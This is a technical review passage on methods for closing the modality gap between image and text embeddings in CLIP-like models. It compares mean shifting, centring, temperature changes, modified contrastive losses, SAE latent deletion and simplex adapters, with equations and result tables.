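Matching latents works around the modality gap without changing the embeddings. Other methods close the gap by moving a trained model's embeddings or by training the encoders differently. If the gap is only a constant offset, closing it should barely change how a model ranks captions for an image. If the rankings change a lot, either the gap is more than a constant offset or the method has altered something else.

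### Moving the means together

The simplest method moves each modality halfway towards the other:

$$x_i' = x_i - \tfrac12 g, \qquad y_j' = y_j + \tfrac12 g .$$

Shifting the embeddings to close the gap makes the image and caption means coincide, and rescaling then returns every embedding to length one. In the constant-offset model, the shift removes the offset coordinate and leaves every embedding with length $\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$, so rescaling stretches them all by the same factor (1.10 at $\gamma = 0.41$). The image–caption cosines rise but keep their order, and concept directions get longer without turning.

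Real embeddings vary slightly in their position along the gap, so the shift leaves them with different lengths and rescaling stretches some more than others. Suppose the centroid distance is 0.82 and an image has a cosine of 0.30 with the right caption and 0.28 with a wrong one, but the right caption lies 0.05 nearer to the images along the gap than the wrong one does. After the shift, both captions have a dot product of 0.46 with the image, but the right one has a length of 0.92 and the wrong one 0.90. After rescaling, the right caption has a cosine of 0.54 and the wrong one 0.56, so the wrong caption now ranks first.

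Rescaling also tilts concept directions, because it stretches some captions more than others. If captions that mention green lie 0.05 nearer to the images than other captions, rescaling stretches them about 2% less. This turns a green direction of length 0.3 by two or three degrees. Without rescaling, the direction doesn't turn, because adding the same vector to every caption leaves the differences between captions unchanged.

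Liang and colleagues moved the means of CLIP's image and text embeddings, with mixed effects on downstream tasks. Chowers and colleagues repeated the test on several models and found no consistent pattern. In some cases ImageNet classification improved when the gap was slightly wider than the original, while retrieval on MS COCO was best with the gap unchanged.

Dhimoïla and colleagues compared this shift with centring, which subtracts each modality's own mean. They applied both to SAE reconstructions of embeddings from six models. The table gives the average change in percentage points. Recall is the share of queries for which the right match ranks first, and LAION is the set of web images they used to train the SAEs.

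| Change to the embeddings | Recall on LAION | Recall on COCO | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | +1.0 | +0.4 | +2.0 |
| Moving both means to the midpoint | −8.4 | −11.1 | −2.5 |
| Centring, then adding one random vector to everything | −6.2 | −9.9 | −1.6 |
| Deleting single-modality latents | −2.6 | −5.2 | +0.7 |

Centring closes the gap as well as the midpoint shift does and causes no loss in these tests, so the loss in the second row can't come from closing the gap. The likely cause is the large component that all the embeddings still share after the shift. This component makes up more of the length of items close to the average, so cosine similarity is biased towards them. The random vector in the third row has the same effect.

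Centring with means taken from LAION reduced CLIP's centroid distance to 0.01 on LAION itself, but only from 0.81 to 0.35 on COCO. The offset vector therefore varies somewhat with the kind of image and caption.

### Fewer changed answers under noise

Chowers and colleagues argue that closing the gap makes a model more robust. They define robustness as the probability that an item keeps its nearest neighbour in the other modality when noise moves that modality's embeddings.

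Take an image $x$ and two captions $y_1$ and $y_2$ with midpoint $\bar y$. The image is nearer to the first caption if the margin $(y_1-y_2)\cdot x$ is positive. If independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ moves every coordinate of both captions, the margin changes by a random amount with standard deviation

$$\sqrt2\,\sigma\,\|x-\bar y\| ,$$

provided that the noise leaves the midpoint in place. A shift along the gap does not alter the margin if the gap is perpendicular to $y_1-y_2$. But it shortens $\|x-\bar y\|$, so the same noise changes fewer answers. This is their Theorem 3.4.

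For example, let the image lie 0.82 from the midpoint along the gap and 0.84 in the other directions, with a margin of 0.05 and $\sigma = 0.025$. The noise changes the answer 11% of the time with the gap and 5% without it.

Theorem 3.5 covers accuracy without noise. A shift perpendicular to all differences between captions changes an image's squared distance to every caption by the same amount, so the nearest caption stays the same. Both theorems require this perpendicularity, which holds approximately in the models that Chowers and colleagues measured.

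The benefit also depends on how a system ranks captions. If it uses dot products instead of distances, shifting the captions adds the same number to every score, with or without noise, so the shift can't change any answer. In the example, noise would change 8% of the answers at any gap size.

In practice, the method first subtracts from the gap vector its component in the subspace spanned by the captions, then moves only the modality being retrieved along what remains. The subtraction leaves most of the vector when there are ten class names, but would normally leave nothing with ImageNet's thousand class names in 512 dimensions. A relaxed version therefore ignores directions in which the captions vary little, but it loses some accuracy.

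In tests on pretrained models, closing the gap greatly increased robustness to Gaussian noise, and widening it reduced robustness. Accuracy without noise stayed the same in image classification and in multiple-choice questions about images. Closing the gap also helped when each coordinate was rounded to a fixed set of levels between −3 and 3. This is a harsh test because even 256 levels are 0.023 apart, about half the size of a typical coordinate of a unit vector in 512 dimensions (0.044).

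They also replaced the correct answers to the multiple-choice questions with other accepted answers and drew the wrong answers at random. Accuracy again rose as the gap closed, but the theorems don't explain why. Chowers and colleagues report that rephrasing moves texts almost entirely within the text subspace. If texts stayed exactly within that subspace and closing the gap shifted them exactly perpendicular to it, the nearest answer would not change, so the gain must come from a deviation from at least one of these conditions.

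### Higher temperatures

Raising the temperature during training also closes the gap, but it changes what the encoders learn. Yaras and colleagues trained models from scratch on COCO with the temperatures discussed earlier and tested them on several tasks. Uniformity measures how evenly the embeddings fill the sphere, and values nearer zero are better. Both classification columns show accuracy on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would get 10%.

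| Temperature | Centroid distance | Uniformity | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Caption to image | Image to caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.294 | −1.17 | 13.7% | 65.6% | 68.2% | 78.4% |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 0.669 | −1.21 | 18.5% | 69.4% | 69.9% | 80.7% |
| Fixed at 0.04 | 0.122 | −1.18 | 14.4% | 62.0% | 73.4% | 82.7% |
| Fixed at 0.07 | 0.033 | −1.25 | 11.8% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 82.9% |
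| Fixed at 0.4 | 0.009 | −1.30 | 13.8% | 38.0% | 6.9% | 8.7% |
| Rising from 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.088 | −1.11 | 17.2% | 67.5% | 75.7% | 85.3% |

Yaras and colleagues conclude that a smaller gap improves retrieval and that classification depends more on uniformity. The first claim holds only over part of the range tested. Fixing the temperature at 0.01 instead of learning it more than doubled the gap but improved all four task scores. At 0.4, the gap and the ability to retrieve both nearly vanished. On a harder matching test, in which two images differ in one visual detail, scores stayed between 11.9% and 14.8% with no clear relation to the gap.

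Temperature affects retrieval and classification directly. At low temperatures the encoders learn fine distinctions, while at very high ones the loss hardly penalises confusing similar captions. The rising temperature schedule, which closes the gap as a side effect, had the best retrieval scores and lost little in classification, perhaps because the encoders learn the fine distinctions first.

### Swapping embeddings between modalities

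Yaras and colleagues also tried to close the gap by swapping coordinates between an image's embedding and its caption's during training. Hard swapping exchanges each coordinate with probability one half, and the loss is then computed on the mixed vectors as it would be for an ordinary pair.

The constant-offset model shows why swapping reduces the gap. Without swapping, the offset contributes $-\gamma^2$ to every image–caption cosine, so it cancels in the softmax. With swapping, each image's offset is $+\gamma$ or $-\gamma$ at random, and its caption's offset has the opposite sign. The contribution is still $-\gamma^2$ for a true pair, but for a false pair it is equally likely to be $+\gamma^2$ or $-\gamma^2$. The offset therefore lowers the true pair's score by $\gamma^2$ relative to the average false pair, and the loss falls as the offset shrinks. At $\gamma = 0.41$ the difference is 0.17,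 which a temperature of 0.01 scales up to a large difference of about 17 in the logits.

Swapping during only 1% of training was enough to reduce the centroid distance from 0.294 to 0.095, and it raised caption-to-image retrieval from 68.2% to 69.4%. Training at a fixed temperature of 0.01 gave nearly the same retrieval score with a gap seven times as large. Swapping throughout training reduced the gap to 0.028, but retrieval fell to 47.2% and linear probe accuracy to 39.7%.

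### Changing the loss

Mager and colleagues use a loss called xNCE, which swaps the whole image and caption embeddings between the image and text sides for a chosen share of the pairs in each batch. The incorrect matches for an image then include other images as well as captions. With a gap, an image is on average closer to these other images than to its own caption. In CLIP, two random COCO images have an average cosine of 0.47, compared with about 0.3 for an image and its caption. The loss can make the caption the closest match only by bringing the modalities together or spreading the images apart.

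xNCE nearly closes the gap even at a mixing share of 1%, where each image in a batch of 576 competes with only about five other images. In the digit experiment at $\tau = 0.01$, where mismatched pairs had pushed identical encoders apart, xNCE reduced the centroid distance from 0.75 to 0.09, and the digit probe's accuracy fell from 92.2% to 88.1%.

Fahim and colleagues keep InfoNCE and add three terms, which Mager and colleagues weight equally:

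$$\mathcal L_{\text{unif}} = \tfrac12\log\mathbb E\big[e^{-2\|x_i-x_j\|^2}\big] + \tfrac12\log\mathbb E\big[e^{-2\|y_i-y_j\|^2}\big],$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{cross}} = \log\mathbb E\big[e^{-2\|x_i-y_j\|^2}\big], \qquad \mathcal L_{\text{align}} = \mathbb E\,\|x_i-y_i\| .$$

The first term spreads out each modality, the second pushes images away from captions, and the third, the alignment term, pulls true pairs together. In the constant-offset model, the second term favors a gap, although Mager and colleagues describe it as a counterforce. An offset lowers the second term by $4\gamma^2$ and raises the first by the same amount, so the two effects cancel and the alignment term closes the gap. For perfectly matched content, the alignment term equals $2\gamma$, so its slope stays at 2 however small the gap becomes, whereas the slope of InfoNCE at low temperatures is almost zero.

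Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with each loss. In the table, probe precision is the average precision of linear probes that detect 80 kinds of object from image embeddings.

| Training | Centroid distance | Image probe precision | Right caption ranked first | ImageNet zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE, learned temperature | 0.88 | 18.2 | 75.8% | 51.9% |
| InfoNCE, temperature raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 70.5 | 49.7% | 15.5% |
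| InfoNCE with the three added terms | 0.12 | 60.0 | 76.3% | 43.6% |
| xNCE, 1% mixed | 0.12 | 17.9 | 75.8% | 54.0% |
| xNCE, 50% mixed | 0.05 | 28.9 | 75.2% | 46.3% |

Raising the temperature nearly closed the gap and almost quadrupled the probe precision, but retrieval fell by 26 points (about 15 according to the paper's text). Narrowing the gap does not by itself make objects easier to read from the embeddings, because the 1% xNCE model also has a small gap and its probe precision is no higher than the baseline's.

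The low precision may reflect the probes more than the embeddings. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues trained probes for the same 80 objects on ordinary CLIP embeddings, which have the gap, and reached an F1 score of 67.9. Mager and colleagues trained their probes alongside the encoders at a fixed learning rate. Low temperatures squeeze the embeddings into a narrow range, so a probe needs large weights to separate the objects and may not learn them before training ends. High temperatures and the uniformity terms both spread the embeddings out, which is consistent with the two high scores.

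Retrieval hardly changed in the four low-temperature models, although their centroid distances ranged from 0.05 to 0.88. Classification of unfamiliar images changed more. The 1% xNCE model beat the baseline on all four datasets tested, by 0.7 to 4.2 points, but this gain shrank with more mixing. The added terms lowered ImageNet accuracy by eight points. Fahim and colleagues had found that these terms improved zero-shot classification, so the result probably depends on how the model is trained.

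### Deleting directions

Removing directions from a trained model can take out more than a constant offset. Schrodi and colleagues projected out the few coordinates that carry most of the difference between the image and text means. Dhimoïla and colleagues report that this made CLIP worse even at matching images with captions, evidently because those coordinates also encode content.

Dhimoïla and colleagues instead use the SAE they trained with the Iso-Energy penalty. They encode an embedding, zero every latent that is active in only one modality, and reconstruct the embedding from the remaining latents. They compared the methods on CLIP with a stricter measure of separation, a classifier that uses an embedding's distance to its tenth-nearest image. Chance level is again 50%.

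| Method | Centroid distance | Linear separability | Distance-based separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 100% | 100% |
| Removing a few coordinates | 0.22 | 100% | 98% |
| Centring | 0.00 | 50% | 99% |
| Projecting out the gap vector | 0.00 | 50% | 89% |
| Deleting single-modality latents | 0.01 | 50% | 63% |

After centring, the linear score has to be 50%, because zero weights are optimal for a logistic regression on two groups of equal size with the same mean. The distance-based score shows that the two groups still occupy different regions. Only deleting latents made them overlap substantially, so the gap in CLIP includes content that varies from item to item as well as a constant offset.

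Deletion's effect on performance is less clear. On COCO, recall fell in all six models, by 3 to 10 points, and the smallest CLIP model lost the most, going from 53.4% to 43.0%. Dhimoïla and colleagues' conclusion that deletion does no harm is roughly true for the larger models on LAION. These comparisons leave out a larger loss from reconstructing the embeddings. Before deletion, the smallest CLIP model's reconstructed embeddings classified only 35.0% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with CLIP's usual accuracy of about 60%. The method is therefore better suited to analysis than to replacing the embeddings in a search engine.

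Deleting single-modality latents also helps when text is used to edit an image embedding. For example, a user might try to turn a photo of a ruby into a sapphire by adding the text embedding of "is not red but blue" to the photo's embedding. This also adds everything specific to text, and the result resembles neither modality. Dhimoïla and colleagues delete the single-modality latents from the text embedding before adding it. In a fashion search task with SigLIP, this made the edited embeddings more like those of real images, lowering the distance-based separability between the two from 99% to 70%. Search accuracy, measured as the average of the shares of searches with the right item in the top 10 and in the top 50, rose only from 79.4% to 81.2% for SigLIP and from 68.1% to 68.3% for CLIP.

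### Moving from the sphere to the simplex

Gupta, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Gap via Simplex-Constrained Representations*, freeze a pretrained model and add a small trainable network, called an adapter, that both modalities share. A softmax turns the adapter's output into non-negative numbers that add up to one, so every embedding lies on the probability simplex. The similarity of two embeddings is minus half the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates.

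Gupta and colleagues report that centroid distances fall by 97% to 99% on five datasets, but distances on the simplex are much shorter to begin with. A vector that spreads its total of one evenly over 100 coordinates has a length of only 0.1. They therefore also give a relative gap, the centroid distance divided by the typical distance of an embedding from its own centroid. The table shows their COCO results with FLAVA, an image-text model. The retrieval score, NDCG@10, is higher when the right item ranks nearer the top of the first ten results.

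| Adapter | Centroid distance | Relative gap | Caption to image | Image to caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.810 | 1.00 | 0.630 | 0.529 |
| Linear | 0.647 | 0.73 | 0.711 | 0.644 |
| Linear with softmax | 0.021 | 0.48 | 0.691 | 0.593 |
| Two-layer | 0.411 | 0.44 | 0.688 | 0.615 |
| Two-layer with softmax | 0.012 | 0.24 | 0.686 | 0.606 |

Adding the softmax to the linear adapter reduces the centroid distance by a factor of 31. The embeddings' spread around their centroids shrinks by a factor of 20, so most of the reduction is a change of scale. Relative to that spread, the distance falls by only about a third. Retrieval on COCO and Flickr30k was slightly worse when the adapters included the softmax than when they didn't, although some audio results improved.

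The simplex doesn't strictly force both modalities to use the same coordinates, although Gupta and colleagues argue that it does. Images could put a share $\alpha$ of their total on a coordinate that captions never use, and captions could put the same share on one that images never use. This adds $\alpha$ to the distance between every image and every caption and multiplies the rest by $1-\alpha$. The constant cancels in the contrastive loss, just as the offset on the sphere does. The simplex clearly reduces the gap in these experiments, but its geometry alone doesn't rule one out.

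### Clusters that mix images and captions

A constant offset does not change rankings, so removing it should matter most for tasks that compare items of both modalities at once. Grassucci and colleagues make this argument for clustering. If every image lies $+\gamma$ and every caption $-\gamma$ from the centre of its class along the gap, the offset adds $\gamma^2$ to the average squared distance from that centre in every class.

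The effect appears in k-means, which divides points into groups with the smallest possible squared distances to the group means. Suppose photos and captions of cats and dogs form four equally large, compact groups, which k-means must divide into two clusters. Dividing them by animal lowers the average squared distance by $(d/2)^2$, where $d$ is the distance between the cat and dog centres, while dividing them by modality lowers it by $\gamma^2$. The algorithm therefore separates photos from captions whenever the centroid distance $2\gamma$ exceeds $d$. At a centroid distance of 0.82, this will happen for many pairs of classes.

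Grassucci and colleagues close the gap by adding two terms to the contrastive loss. The first is the squared distance between true partners. The second spreads out the midpoints of the pairs. A gap does not lower this second term, because the offsets cancel at the midpoint. On datasets with two or three modalities, this improved clustering by several points on V-measure, a score that is high when clusters match classes. Retrieval stayed about the same or improved slightly.

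Their loss also pulls matching image-text pairs together in ways unrelated to the offset, so the better clusters may not come from closing the gap alone. Subtracting each modality's mean before clustering would be a useful control and might be a sufficient fix.

### Concept directions and the case for keeping a gap

Of these methods, only adding a constant vector without rescaling is guaranteed to preserve concept directions already found within one modality. Centring followed by rescaling tilts them slightly. Projecting out the gap vector removes each direction's component along it, but this would turn a typical direction by only about three degrees because the gap is nearly perpendicular to the differences between images. Deleting latents can erase a concept if the SAE represents it only in images or only in text.

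New temperatures, swaps and loss terms change the encoders, so directions found in the old model may not apply to the new one. The linear probes in Yaras et al. and Mager et al. measure how well a new probe performs on each model, but not whether the old directions still apply. The adapters in Gupta et al. leave the original embeddings available, but their softmax is nonlinear, so adding a concept reduces the weight of every other coordinate by an amount that depends on the rest of the image.

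Users do not always need to remove the gap. A constant offset barely hurts retrieval or zero-shot classification, and the low temperatures that preserve it often help with both. Schrodi and colleagues suggest that the gap also lets a model adjust its confidence when the temperature is frozen. Mager and colleagues cite work in which preserving the gap, or compensating for it, helped CLIP learn new tasks in sequence.

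Content that belongs to only one modality may also be worth keeping. Dhimoïla and colleagues cite an information-theoretic argument that a model needs it to perform well within that modality. For example, someone searching for badly cropped photos needs the image latents that captions never mention. Centring removes the constant but keeps this content. Anyone who stores the two means can undo the centring later, as long as they didn't also rescale.
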